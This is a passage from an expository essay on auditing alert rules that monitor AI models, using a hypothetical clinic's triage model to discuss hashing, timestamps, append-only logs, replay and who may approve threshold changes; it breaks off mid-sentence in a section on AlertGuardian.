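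Suppose a model classes 900 of 1,000 patients as low risk and 100 as high risk. Without treatment, 5% of the low-risk group and 60% of the high-risk group will fall ill. The model predicts illness only for the high-risk group, so it is wrong about 5% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk ones. If doctors treat 90 of the high-risk patients, the error rate among untreated patients is 49 in 910, or 5.4%. If doctors lose faith in the model and treat nobody, the rate is 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. An alert set at 7% would then fire even though the model is as good as before.

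Within each risk group, however, the error rate has not moved. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring performance at each level of predicted risk, for example whether 60% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 60% do fall ill. They prove that this works if either of two conditions holds:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of anything else the monitor records, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would have fallen ill.
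- Doctors do act on signs that the monitor can't see, but this distorts the untreated group by the same amount throughout. The level is then wrong, but a change in it is still real.

Neither condition is certain to hold. Doctors usually have information that the model lacks, and they may use the model differently as they become familiar with it. Retraining and monitoring must also use separate data.

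Their own monitor is a CUSUM chart whose control limit they recalculate as data arrive, because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing and the model's initial performance isn't known exactly. They tried it on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart raised an alert during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version that nobody updated, while a version that they kept retraining stayed accurate.

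Even when the conditions hold, doctors' trust in the model slows detection. If they treat nearly every patient it marks as high-risk, almost no untreated patients remain to show whether those warnings are still right. A rule for such a model should set a minimum number of untreated patients at each risk level and record the result as missing when there are fewer, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for good performance.

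## Showing that the rule came first

Suppose an auditor visits the clinic in August 2027, and the manager reports that rule TRIAGE-ERR-01 raised no alerts in the spring. The register entry carries a February date. Before relying on the report, the auditor has to establish four things:

- The rule existed before the data it judged.
- It was the only rule the clinic registered for that purpose.
- It was the rule that the software ran.
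- The reported alerts, or the lack of them, follow from the rule and the recorded data.

No established standard sets out how to prove all four for an alert rule. The closest examples are machine-learning papers from 2026 whose authors pre-registered their experiments and published the evidence, including what went wrong.

### Dated documents and commits

An outsider will believe the date on an internal document only if colleagues who saw it at the time confirm it, and an auditor then has to trust those colleagues.

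A version-control commit is somewhat better. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project's files, and in Git, the most widely used system, each commit's identifier depends on its contents and on the identifier of the commit before it. If someone alters an old commit, every later identifier changes. But the commit's date comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. The author can also rebuild the whole history without detection if nobody else has a copy. The earliest date an outsider can rely on is therefore the date of the push, when the author uploads the commits to a server that someone else runs.

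Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested ways of predicting which borrowers will default, and lists the commit and push times for each registered design. Two of the designs went public late. Tan committed one on 7 July 2026 and pushed it nearly 15 hours later, after some of the model fits it governed had run. Tan committed the other on 10 July and pushed it more than 21 hours later, after all the fits its decision rule depended on. Tan had also planned to lodge that design with an outside registry, but dropped the plan before running any fits.

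For these two designs, the evidence is the local chain of commits. It shows that each design comes before later commits in the published history, but not that it came before the fits, since Tan could have rebuilt the chain at any time before the push. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Tan discloses both delays. Two other designs went public within about a minute of the commit, so publishing these two just as quickly would have taken almost no extra effort.

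Dates this close together also need a time zone. The second late design is named for 11 July but its commit is dated 10 July, because Tan used local time for the name and UTC for the commit.

### Hashing the register entry

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a digest 64 characters long. The digest of "8" begins 2c624232, and the digest of "9" begins 19581e27. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

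The clinic lodges a full copy of its entry with an outside safety board, so it doesn't need a hash to prove what the entry said. But suppose it wanted to keep the text private for now. It could still commit to it:

1. The clinic writes the entry as a plain text file.
2. It adds a salt, which is a long random string, as the last line.
3. It runs the file through SHA-256 and sends only the digest to the board on 22 February.
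4. In August it gives the auditor the file, including the salt.
5. The auditor runs the file through SHA-256 and compares the result with the digest that the board holds.

A shortened version of the file might look like this:

```
id: TRIAGE-ERR-01
version: 1.0
condition: more than 8 errors in 200
persistence: 3 successive readings
salt: b7e41c90d25f8a3368f0c7ad914e2b5c
```

If anyone had changed the 8 to a 12 in the meantime, the digests would not match. An extra space would also change the digest, so the clinic has to keep the exact file and not retype it.

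The salt is necessary because the rule is short. Suppose an outsider knows the clinic's standard wording and wants to find the threshold and the number of readings. The threshold is between 0 and 200, and the number of readings is probably no more than 30, which leaves about 6,000 possible files. A laptop can hash them all in well under a second and find the one whose digest matches. The salt above has 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, so each of those files has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible versions.

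A matching digest shows that the text has not changed since somebody made the digest, but it doesn't show when they made it. The manager could choose a threshold and hash the entry in May, then say that she did both in February.

Xun (2026) relied on hashes in this way in *Located but Not Releasable*, which tested whether knowledge hidden inside a small language model could be located and then made to affect its answers. Before each stage, Xun hashed the pass marks and the exact sentences to publish for each possible outcome, and recorded the hashes in a log. But Xun kept the log and mentions no outside timestamp, so readers have only Xun's word for the order. The log does include failed tests and a correction of Xun's first account of a result, which is some evidence of good faith.

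Xun also used MD5, an older hash function. Researchers have known since 2004 how to create a collision, which is two different files with the same MD5 digest, and an ordinary computer can now produce the simplest kind in seconds. A dishonest registrant could prepare two entries in February, one with a threshold of 8 and one with 12, log their shared digest, and later produce whichever entry suited them. Both files would contain some meaningless characters, which would stand out in a short text file but could go unnoticed in a PDF or an archive of code.

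Nobody has shown a practical way to create a file with the same MD5 digest as one that someone else wrote honestly, so MD5 still gives some protection against later tampering by outsiders. But pre-registration is mostly meant to guard against dishonesty by the registrant. There is no sign that Xun exploited the weakness, but SHA-256 would have been just as easy to use.

### Dates from outside

A hash does not show when a file existed, so the registrant sends it to an outside timestamping service, which returns a receipt showing that the hash existed by a certain time. OpenTimestamps, a free service, combines many hashes into one and records the result in the Bitcoin blockchain, which no single party can easily rewrite. The date is accurate only to within a few hours. The receipt is useless without the file, so the registrant has to keep both.

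With a third-party deposit, another organisation keeps the text as well as the date. The registrant then can't lose the file or quietly withhold it, but outsiders have to trust the organisation not to backdate entries for the registrant.

The two methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Fischetti (2026) did so in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, a study of whether reusing batches of training data saves time, energy or data. Fischetti registered the plan with OSF, a public registry for research plans, and obtained OpenTimestamps receipts for versions 4 to 6 of the registration document. Versions 1 to 3 have no receipts of their own, but the fourth version lists them as already in force, which shows only that they existed by the time it was stamped.

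Fischetti also reports looking at the main results twice before the experiment finished, once after three of the eight repetitions and once after 106 of the 144 runs. Neither look changed the rules of the main analysis, but the second led to two further experiments. The timestamp receipts date only the rule, so they could not have revealed either look. An auditor also needs to know when people first saw the data.

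In research, it is often impossible to check that a plan came before the analysis. Tan's mortgage data were years old, so a researcher could have tried several analyses before writing down a plan, and the plan's timestamp would not show it. The clinic's rule is easier to check. If the safety board's date of 22 February is right, the rule was written before anyone could have seen the messages patients would send in March.

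An experimenter can also show that the rules came first by generating the data after recording them. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) tested whether the parts of an AI system learn more general skills when each sees less of the input. Marincat recorded a SHA-256 digest for each of 38 files of code and decision rules, and deposited them with Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, on 11 September 2026. Marincat drew the random seed used to generate the test problems only after the deposit.

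The study still broke one of its own rules. Marincat had promised not to run the main evaluation until all 60 systems had finished training, so that early results could not influence the rest of the work. Instead, the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, and 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last system had finished training. Marincat reports making no design changes in response to the results, but acknowledges that the protection failed. The deposit proves that the rule existed but could not enforce it. Nor can a deposit enforce the clinic's promise that nurses label messages without seeing the model's answer.

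### Rules registered in bulk

On 22 February the clinic could submit ten sealed entries, identical except for their thresholds, which run from 5 to 14. In August it could open whichever one gave the result it wanted, and that entry would have a matching digest and the right date.

The eleven-day series in the clinic's earlier table shows how much this would help. If an alert requires three successive readings, thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 trigger it on day 4, a threshold of 8 triggers it on day 7, and thresholds of 9 or more never do. A manager who wanted a clean record would open the entry with a threshold of 9 and not mention the others.

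Consecutive numbering lets an auditor detect when a clinic has sealed several rules and opened only one. If the board numbers sealed entries as they arrive, a clinic's ten entries might be numbers 41 to 50. When the clinic opens number 45, the auditor can see that there are nine others and ask to read them. The board has to issue the numbers, because a clinic that numbered its own entries could leave out the awkward ones or start a second series under another name. The purpose of each entry should also be readable while the entry is sealed, so that the auditor knows which ones to compare.

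Numbering a log's entries may not reveal that one is missing. Xun's log has 25 entries, but the main numbers run only to 19 because some are sub-entries. A reader would notice a missing main number but might overlook a missing sub-entry.

Outside timestamps make bulk registration easier, because a registrant can stamp a thousand files for free without anyone seeing a list of them. The clinic could also register different rules in two registries. An auditor can't search every registry, but if the clinic announces beforehand which one counts, the auditor can ignore rules registered anywhere else.

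### Append-only logs

An append-only log is a record that people can add entries to but can't remove them from. It can hold rules, changes to rules, daily readings and alerts. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rank logs of AI agents' actions by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit entries without leaving a trace. The next level prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. Above that, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the highest level, the operator also signs entries digitally, so outsiders can verify them without relying on the operator's system.

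A hash chain alone does not stop the operator from altering the log. If the clinic holds the only copy, it can change the reading for 5 April and recompute every later link. It can also cut off the last week, because the shortened chain is still valid. A digital signature shows that the clinic vouches for the log, but the clinic could sign the altered version too. To make such changes detectable, the clinic can send the latest digest to the safety board each evening. If it later changes anything recorded up to that evening, the log will no longer match the board's digest.

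Such records need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each of an agent's actions before it is taken and writing a tamper-evident record of it. The clinic has only one reading a day, so it would not notice the delay.

The table sets out how far each method goes towards the four proofs.

| Method | Rule came first | Only rule for the purpose | Rule that ran | Alerts follow from it |
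|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated internal document | Only on the author's word | No | No | No |
| Version-control commit | From the date of the push | No | No | No |
| Hash | No; shows only that the text is unchanged | No | Helps, if someone compares it with the running rule | No |
| Outside timestamp | Yes | No | No | No |
| Third-party deposit | Yes, if the third party is honest | Yes, if it numbers and lists all entries | No | No |
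| Append-only log | Yes, if an outsider regularly receives the latest digest | Only for rules in that log | Yes, if it reliably records which rule the software loaded | Supplies the data for checking |

### Whether the registered rule ran

Even an honest registrant may find that part of a rule never ran. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. The registered test for including a family of models required steering to change the behaviour by at least 25 percentage points and to beat a randomly chosen direction. The second part of the test never ran. Applying it afterwards would have removed one of the eight cases, but that case showed no clear effect. Pinto also found that no code in the project could have produced some of the registered outcomes.

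The clinic's entry has clauses that could fail in the same way. Under one, three days without a reading in any seven count as an alert, but an engineer might never have written the code for it. Nobody would notice until staff stopped labelling messages. The clinic can check for this by feeding the monitor invented data that should trigger each clause in turn. It should repeat the test after every software change and keep the output.

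It is easy to neglect to save the output of checks. Marincat required every rented computer to pass checks before it joined the experiment, but did not keep the transcripts of most of them. The checks may all have run as planned, but readers can't confirm it. A transcript also has to show the actual result of each check, since a program can report success after a check has failed.

Putting the hash of one record inside another links rule and alert more directly. Marincat corrected a wrong total in a file of expected values 33 seconds before running the final analysis, according to the project's own clocks. Marincat notes that these times are not third-party receipts. But the record of the analysis contains the hash of the corrected file, so the file must have existed by the time the record was made, even if the clocks were wrong.

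The clinic could also have its software hash the rule file it has loaded and write the digest into every daily record, whether or not an alert fires. The auditor would compare those digests with the one the board holds. If an engineer had raised the threshold from 8 to 12 for a week in April and then restored it, seven records would carry the wrong digest. This assumes that the software computes the digest from the file it uses. An engineer could still enter the expected digest by hand, and only recalculating the alerts would reveal it.

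### Replaying the alerts

Replaying a rule means running it again on the stored data and comparing the results with the alerts the organisation reported. A threshold rule leaves no room for judgement, so two people with the same rule and the same readings should get the same alerts. Anyone could replay the clinic's rule over eleven days by hand.

The replay has to use the readings as they stood when the software checked them. The clinic's series has nine errors on day 5. Suppose a doctor decides on day 9 that one of them was not an error. The corrected count of eight breaks the run of three bad days, so a replay on the corrected figures gives no alert, even though the monitor correctly raised one on day 7. The clinic's entry avoids this problem by fixing each count at 18:00 and logging corrections separately.

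The auditor also needs the time of each check and the state of the alert when the replay starts. If one check ran a minute early and the 48-hour hold therefore didn't trigger an alert, a replay that assumes perfectly regular checks would wrongly produce one.

A missing field can make a replay impossible. When Nian and colleagues compare a record with a policy, they find that it complies, violates the policy, or is undecidable. They prove that if a policy depends on a field the log never recorded, the result is always undecidable, however many events the log contains. If the clinic stored the number of errors each day but not the number of messages checked, the auditor could not tell nine errors in 200 from nine errors in 120. Under the clinic's rule, nine in 200 counts towards an alert, while nine in 120 does not count as a reading.

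Researchers can also use stored records to correct an honest mistake. Xun's experiment included a detector that was supposed to switch on an intervention when a score passed a threshold. Xun first recorded that the intervention disturbed the model without helping. But the individual records showed that the detector had not fired once in the 2,400 cases that needed the intervention, so the intervention had never been tried on them. The detector had also fired in about 7% of another set of cases, where it should almost never have fired. The summary statistics from calibration had shown neither problem.

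Replay can't detect whether nurses have become more lenient. To check the readings themselves, the auditor needs the original messages, the model's answers, the nurses' labels and someone qualified to relabel a sample. Honest disagreements between the old and new labels should go in both directions, so if the nurses' labels are more favourable to the model in nearly all of them, the auditor has a reason to look further.

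### Data stored for the registered rules

The clinic can easily keep all its data, since 200 labels a day come to only 73,000 a year. A large service may record thousands of measurements every few seconds and want to save space. The public Prometheus servers that Serykh took data from keep only 31 days of it, so replaying an older alert requires a saved copy of the data, such as the one Serykh made.

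Ordinary lossy compression saves space by storing approximate values, but a small error near a threshold can create or remove an alert. Serykh tested a compressor that kept every value accurate to within a thousandth of the data's range. On three artificial series, it changed 17, 929 and 10,655 alert states.

Serykh's own method calculates how far each value can move before any registered rule would give a different result, and discards detail up to that limit. It can therefore change values far from every threshold a great deal, but must keep a value exact if it sits right at one. The program then decompresses its output, reruns every rule and repairs any decision that has changed.

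On 13 real series, covering 7 days and then 30, the method preserved all 9,055 firings and every pending period. The compressed data took 1.0 to 1.5 bits per value, compared with about 25 for lossless compression. Serykh had to choose new thresholds to get any firings, because the real ones produced none on these healthy servers. The result is therefore a demanding test of the method, but not evidence of how often alerts fire in practice.

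Serykh acknowledges that the method preserves only the alerts of the rules it was given, so a rule that an auditor thinks of later may give the wrong result on the compressed data. The clinic's rules distinguish only four ranges of daily errors: 6 or fewer (for clearing), 7 or 8, 9 to 20, and more than 20 (for the critical alert). A compressor could change any count within its range without affecting an alert. Over the eleven days, the model made 93 errors in 2,200 messages, or 4.2%. The compressed counts could add up to anything from 68 to 154, which is 3.1% to 7.0%. An auditor with only the compressed counts could not tell whether the average error rate had exceeded 4%.

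An auditor is quite likely to ask questions like that, because one purpose of an audit is to find problems that the registered rules missed. An organisation that compresses its data this way should keep the originals until the audit is over. If it can't, it can use the option in Serykh's program that limits how far any single value may move, which makes the files larger but bounds the error for every later question.

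### Thresholds that only an auditor sees

Some organisations have good reasons to hide a threshold. If a company investigates any account that sends 50 suspicious requests in an hour, an attacker who knows the figure can stop at 49. Even the clinic might want to hide its threshold from the nurses who label messages, since a nurse who knows that a ninth error could lead to eleven hours of extra reading may hesitate to record it.

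A salted hash lets a clinic prove that it wrote an alert rule by a given date without making the threshold public. The clinic publishes the hash in February and shows an auditor the full entry and the salt in August. The auditor confirms that the entry matches the hash, compares the entry with the rule that ran, replays the alerts and publishes the result without the threshold.

The clinic can keep the threshold secret while revealing the rest of the entry. To do this, it can hash each row with a different salt, hash the list of those digests, and lodge the resulting digest. Later it can publish every row except the threshold, along with those rows' salts and the threshold row's digest. Readers can then recompute the lodged digest and confirm that the metric, the response and the approver are the ones the clinic registered in February.

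The auditor has to judge whether the hidden threshold is reasonable, as well as check that it matches its digest. A threshold of 199 errors in 200 would pass every check on dates and digests, but the alert would almost never fire. Readers have to take the auditor's word for this while the threshold is secret, so secrecy works better if it ends on a fixed date. Fischetti's OSF registration stays closed until 10 August 2027. Readers can then use the SHA-256 digest Fischetti has published to compare the registered plan with the copy submitted alongside the paper. The clinic could similarly publish an old threshold once a new one replaces it.

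A hidden threshold is also easy to reveal by accident. If the clinic published that its rule takes an average of 23 days to detect a doubling of errors, anyone who knew the sample size and the persistence window could work out that the threshold was 8. Publishing daily counts with alert dates would also reveal it, because 8 is the only threshold that produces a first alert on day 7 in the eleven-day series.

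## Who may approve, change or override a rule

A dated copy and a replay can show which rule the clinic ran, but not whether the clinic was right to change it. The entry for TRIAGE-ERR-01 requires a new version for any change and names the clinical safety lead as the approver of version 1.0. It does not specify who may approve version 1.1, on what grounds, or what happens to a run of bad readings already under way.

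### Six things people do to a rule

| Act | What happens | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The clinic files a rule for the first time. | Version 1.0 goes to the safety board on 22 February. |
| Recalibration | Staff recompute a number in the rule from newer data. | The average for April replaces the January baseline. |
| Amendment | Someone makes a dated, reasoned change and leaves the earlier version readable. | Version 1.1 lowers the threshold from 8 to 7 from 1 June. |
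| Override | An alert fires, and a person decides not to take the registered response. The rule stays as it is. | A trainee mislabelled a batch, so the duty manager does not ask nurses to read every message. |
| Muting | Someone stops the notifications for a time, while the software goes on checking the rule. | Nobody gets a page during a weekend software test. |
| Post hoc change | Someone changes the rule after seeing data that it judges, and applies the change to those data. | On 12 May the manager raises the threshold to 12, then reports that early May had no alerts. |

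A change can be both an amendment and post hoc, because "amendment" describes how people record a change and "post hoc" describes when they made it and which data they applied it to. If the manager writes a dated amendment on 12 May and applies it to the first week of May, the change is post hoc even though it is well documented. The documentation still helps, because a reader can undo the change and see what the old rule would have reported.

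Unlike an override, which requires someone to review a particular alert and decide what to do about it, a mute lets alerts pass unreviewed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* therefore recommends that operators keep their suppression rules open to audit and never use them to hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. At the clinic, nobody should be able to mute the critical rule, and every other mute should have a named owner and an expiry time.

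Overrides can also add up to a change that nobody registered. If the duty manager overrides every alert in which the counts were only 9 or 10, the clinic's real threshold is 10, even though the registered threshold is lower.

### What an approval should record

An approval of a change should list the evidence that the approver saw, along with the role, name, date, version and reason. For example, if the reason is that the old threshold gave too many false alerts, a reader can check this only if the record lists those alerts and names the person who judged them false.

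The record should also state whether the approver had seen any results that the change would affect. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, does this for a research protocol. Each frozen file has a section for dated amendments, and each amendment records whether anyone had inspected the results before the decision.

*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes putting checks, called gates, between the stages of building and running an AI system. Each gate has a machine-readable record that lists the measured value, the threshold, the rule's identifier, and the evidence files with their SHA-256 digests and signers. Catapang reports no results from using this design. For the clinic, the digests would identify the exact spreadsheet the safety lead was looking at.

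An approver may forget which daily counts she has seen. The clinic publishes each count at 18:05, so a log of who opened the page would be better evidence than her memory.

A record for the June amendment might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | TRIAGE-ERR-01, version 1.0 to 1.1: threshold lowered from 8 to 7 |
| In force | From the reading of 1 June 2027 |
| Proposed by | Duty manager, by name, 17 May |
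| Evidence | Daily readings from 1 March to 15 May, with the file's digest |
| Affected data seen | None. The approver had seen readings up to 15 May, and the change affects only readings from 1 June. |
| Reason | If errors doubled, version 1.0 would take 23 days on average to raise an alert. Version 1.1 would take 11. |
| Approved by | Clinical safety lead, by name, 20 May |

### Who should not approve alone

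Catapang warns that organisations might set permissive thresholds so that their own deployments pass, and asks for written justification and independent review. It seems sensible to go further and prevent anyone whose work an alert would stop, or who would have to staff the response, from relaxing a rule alone. This suggestion is based on reasoning about incentives, not on evidence from organisations that have tried it.

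The duty manager has to find the extra nursing time during an alert, and she knows best which alerts wasted it. She should therefore be able to propose a looser threshold and supply the evidence for it, but someone else should have to approve it.

The safety lead may have the opposite bias. If she would take the blame for a missed message but doesn't have to staff the response, she can insist on a threshold that produces a stream of useless alerts. Requiring both signatures for a looser threshold lets each check the other. If they can't agree within, say, ten working days, the outside safety board can decide, and the old rule stays in force until it does.

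Separate job titles don't guarantee independence. The safety lead may report to the duty manager, or one person may hold both roles in a small clinic. An outsider can countersign, but may know too little to object. A list of past alerts that the new rule would have removed would help, because the outsider needs little expertise to question it.

Catapang's examples show how easily an exception can be signed by someone who benefits from it. When a model fails a fairness check, a responsible-AI reviewer has to approve its release. When it becomes too toxic, the safety lead signs off the fix. But when a deployment would exceed its carbon budget, the platform owner records the trade-offs and signs the release record, and the platform owner may be the person who wanted the deployment.

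### The case for recalibrating, and the danger

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recalibrating thresholds and baselines at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update or a large shift in the data. There are good reasons for this, but also for leaving them unchanged, as pre-registration calls for.

Rules that nobody revises can become useless. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, studied a large internet company they call Company-X, where engineers often treated an alert rule as valid indefinitely once written. The company had more than 200,000 rules for over 200 cloud systems. More than 70% of the systems sent at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some sent tens of thousands a day without any failures. The causes included duplicate rules and fixed thresholds that no longer suited the traffic.

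Unrestricted recalibration can be just as harmful. Suppose the clinic resets its threshold every month to twice the previous month's average, and the model's error rate grows by a tenth each month. After a year the model sorts 6.3% of messages wrongly, more than three times the original rate. Because the threshold has also risen, from 8 to about 23, the alert has probably never fired. If the threshold had stayed at 8, the alert would probably have fired by the ninth month.

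### Registering the revision procedure

An organisation can register how it will revise a rule along with the rule itself, including what will trigger a revision, how far the numbers may change and who must approve it. A recalibration that follows this procedure is then consistent with the registration. The US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans for medical devices use a similar idea.

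*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this procedure. The system supervises AI agents that coordinate patients' care, for example by arranging a move from hospital to a nursing facility. Software checks each action an agent proposes against written rules before the action takes effect. The team has tried the system on past and synthetic patient records but not in live care, so the work shows how the procedure could operate but doesn't show that it makes care safer.

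ClinGuard divides its settings into invariants, which no hospital unit may change, and tunables, which a unit may adjust within a declared range. The invariants include the following:

- Every action that would change something goes through all the checks.
- Every claim points to its source.
- Unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval.
- The system records every verdict.
- Every workflow has a named owner and a route for escalating problems.

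The tunables are numeric cut-offs, time limits, risk levels and the choice of reviewer. The registry rejects any specification that omits an invariant or sets a tunable outside its range. Even when a change stays within range, people have to review it and test it on stored cases, checking for both actions it would newly allow and actions it would newly block.

A declared range protects nobody if it is too wide, so the clinic should work out its range from the delays it can tolerate. For an alert that needs three successive readings, the threshold has this effect:

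| Alert fires above | Mean wait after errors double to 4% |
|---|---|
| 6 errors | 7 days |
| 7 errors | 11 days |
| 8 errors | 23 days |
| 9 errors | 61 days |
| 10 errors | 208 days |

If the clinic won't accept an average wait of more than a month, the highest threshold it can allow is 8. The lower limit depends on false alerts. At 6 there might be as many as six a year if bad days cluster, which may be all the nurses will put up with. The revision clause could then read as follows:

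| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggers for a review | The start of each quarter; a new model release; a relevant change in medical guidelines; more than two overrides in a month |
| Permitted range | Threshold of 6, 7 or 8; baseline of no more than 5 errors in 200 |
| Approval within the range | Clinical safety lead for a tighter rule; safety lead and duty manager together for a looser one |
| Approval outside the range | Safety lead, duty manager and outside safety board |
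| Start | At least seven days after approval, and never in the middle of a run of bad readings or while an alert is open |
| Old version | Stays readable, and runs in shadow mode beside the new one for 90 days |

In ClinGuard, if staff override a workflow's alerts too often, the team also adjusts the threshold in shadow mode, and the new value takes effect only after clinicians have reviewed it. Frequent overrides are a useful sign that a rule is annoying people for no benefit, but staff who know about the trigger could override sound alerts to get a looser rule. The clinic's clause therefore treats overrides as a reason to review the rule, not to loosen it, and the reviewer should be someone who did not make the overrides.

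### Six questions about any change

No procedure will foresee every change. These questions apply whether or not a revision followed one:

1. *Had anyone who proposed or approved the change seen the data it affects?* If not, they could not have fitted it to those data.
2. *Does it apply backwards?* If it does, and the answer to the first question is yes, the change is post hoc.
3. *Does it loosen or tighten the rule?* Some changes do both. If the clinic moved from "more than 8 on three days" to "more than 10 on one day", the new rule would catch a single day with 11 errors, which the old one would miss. But it would miss 9, 10 and 9. The safe course is to treat a change as loosening if it would lose any alert that the old rule would have raised.
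4. *Who approved it, and what would an alert have cost them?*
5. *Can outsiders still read the old version?*
6. *What would the old rule have reported?*

The last question is often the most useful, because anyone can answer it without judging people's motives. The clinic runs both versions of the rule over the same readings and lists the alerts that the change adds or removes. Frontier developers who revise a capability threshold can also answer it by publishing the verdicts under the old and new wording side by side.

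The comparison needs data on which the old and new rules could give different results. In one set of ClinGuard's bench tests, the software approved no transactions, partly because the patient records lacked required forms. A replay of those transactions could reveal actions that a new rule would start to allow, but none that it would start to block. Similarly, if the clinic replays a loosened rule over three quiet months, no alerts will disappear, so it should add some invented bad weeks to the test.

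### A frozen rule with two readings

People can change what a rule does without changing its wording. Singh audited claims that compressed language models, which need less memory than the originals, perform about as well. For each claim, Singh checked whether the published test had used enough questions to support it. The answer depends on the margin, the largest difference in accuracy that still counts as equivalent.

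Singh froze the protocol on 15 July 2026. It set a margin of two percentage points and added, in parentheses, "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". The first pass used two points throughout and found that one of the twelve claims rested on too small a test.

Singh then reread the parenthesis. None of the sources had declared a margin in advance, but several reported the difference between the two models' scores. Singh treated the largest reported difference as the claim's margin. This was far stricter, because the number of questions required grows with the inverse square of the margin. A source that reported a difference of 0.15 points would need about 178 times as many questions as it would under the two-point margin.

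The stricter reading raised the count from one claim to five. A separate ruling that one claim's measure did not fit the test reduced it to four, which remained the public figure for ten days. An amendment dated 31 July withdrew the stricter reading because a measured difference is a result, not a tolerance that anyone had adopted. The final count was one claim of eleven, the same one the first pass had identified. The denominator fell because Singh had also excluded a claim that did not meet the registered criteria.

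The stricter reading was a post hoc change by the six questions, since Singh had already seen a result and applied the new reading to the same claims. The stricter reading also made the audit's main finding more striking. There is no sign that this was the motive, and Singh chose the reading more favourable to the sources on several other ambiguous points. Readers can follow what happened because Singh kept the superseded files public and reported every count in order.

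These were published test results, but rules for live alerts can be ambiguous too. The clinic's rule triggers an alert if three days in any seven have no reading. If the clinic closes for a two-day holiday and then loses a day's labels, staff could reasonably disagree about whether the holiday counts toward the three days. The clinic can find some of these ambiguities early by asking two people to apply the draft rule separately to invented data. It should log any later ruling on the rule's meaning as an amendment.

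### A threshold raised on the second of three days

In the clinic's eleven-day series, day 5 had nine errors and day 6 had ten. Suppose that on the evening of day 6 the duty manager raises the threshold from 8 to 10 because she thinks the nurses have been labelling too strictly. Day 7 has twelve errors, and the old rule would have raised an alert that evening. If the new threshold applies to the whole run, day 7 is only the first bad reading, and no alert fires in the remaining four days.

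Even if her amendment applies only from day 7, whether the alert fires that day depends on how the clinic counts days 5 and 6. It fires if they still count as bad readings, since 12 is more than 10, but not if the software judges them again at the new threshold. Few people would think to specify this in an amendment, so the revision clause rules out changes in the middle of a run.

The manager approved a looser rule by herself, after seeing the data, and she would have had to staff the response to an alert. If errors had doubled, the looser rule would have taken an average of 208 days to raise an alert, instead of 23. She may still be right about the nurses. If so, she can let the alert fire and then override the response, giving her reason, so that the record shows both the alert and her decision. She can also ask someone else to relabel a sample.

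### A metric repaired after a bug

The clinic's register entry defines messages to include spam. Suppose an engineer discovers, after two days with nine errors each, that the sampling script has always left spam out. One message in ten is spam, and the model never gets it wrong, so including it would probably have lowered the count to about eight errors on each day, which is not above the threshold.

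The registered text determines what the metric should be, even though the repair is convenient. Singh faced a similar problem in another part of the study, which compared compressed models with their originals on many tasks. The frozen protocol required the software to try earlier test runs when the latest one failed a check, but the code stopped after the latest run. It also could not read results in a newer format. Fixing both faults raised the number of usable comparisons from 1,155 to 1,707.

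Singh repaired the code after seeing the results, and disclosed this. The protocol already determined what the code should have done, so Singh had little freedom to choose a flattering fix. Singh also published the results from before and after the repair. In the larger group of comparisons, the share with a detectable difference rose from 17.5% to 26.5%. Someone had found the faults by rebuilding the calculation from the protocol instead of rerunning the old code.

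The clinic should likewise correct its script to match the text of its registered entry, starting with the next reading. Under that entry, a day's count stands even if staff later log a correction, so the two counts of nine stand, and a third bad reading would raise the alert. The duty manager could override the response to the alert if a recount supported that decision.

The January baseline has the same fault. With spam included, a normal day has 3.6 errors instead of 4. If the clinic leaves the threshold at 8, the average wait for an alert after errors double rises from 23 days to 54, even though nobody meant to loosen the rule. Lowering the threshold to 7 cuts the wait to 20 days. The clinic therefore needs a new version of the rule, even though the bug was only in the script.

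If the text hadn't mentioned spam, the clinic would have had to choose whether to include it, and should have applied that choice only to later readings. People also tend to search for bugs when they dislike a result. Checking the script on a fixed schedule, including in good weeks, makes it less likely that the clinic finds only the bugs whose fixes improve its results.

### A model update that voids the baseline

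When the clinic replaces release 3.2 of its model with release 3.3, the old baseline no longer describes the system in use. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that evidence about a system can go out of date when its data, model or conditions change. ClinGuard sets a new baseline whenever the acting model, the rules or the workflow changes.

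Setting a new baseline for a worse model can lower the standard. If release 3.3 sorts 4% of messages wrongly and the clinic uses the release's first month as the new baseline, eight errors a day becomes normal. The revision clause prevents this by capping the baseline at five errors in 200 messages. A release that can't meet the cap needs either the safety board's approval or more work.

The clinic can set the new baseline before the switch by running both releases on the same messages while patients still depend on the old one. The nurses label messages without seeing either model's answer, so one set of labels serves for both. Singh gives a formula for the number of messages needed to show that two models are equivalent:

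n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m²

Here d is the share of messages on which exactly one release is right, and m is the largest difference in accuracy that the clinic will accept. The two constants correspond to a 5% error level and an 80% chance of success when the releases are equally accurate. If d is 3% and m is one percentage point, the clinic needs 1,855 messages, or a little over nine days of labels.

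Whoever approves the new version will have seen the trial data but none of the live readings it will apply to. The update can therefore be less open to bias than changing one number during a week of bad readings, even though it replaces the model, the baseline and perhaps the threshold.

### Software that rewrites alert rules

AlertGuardian uses language models to reduce the flood of alerts at Company-X. Every 30 minutes it looks for rules that produce a lot of noise and does the following:

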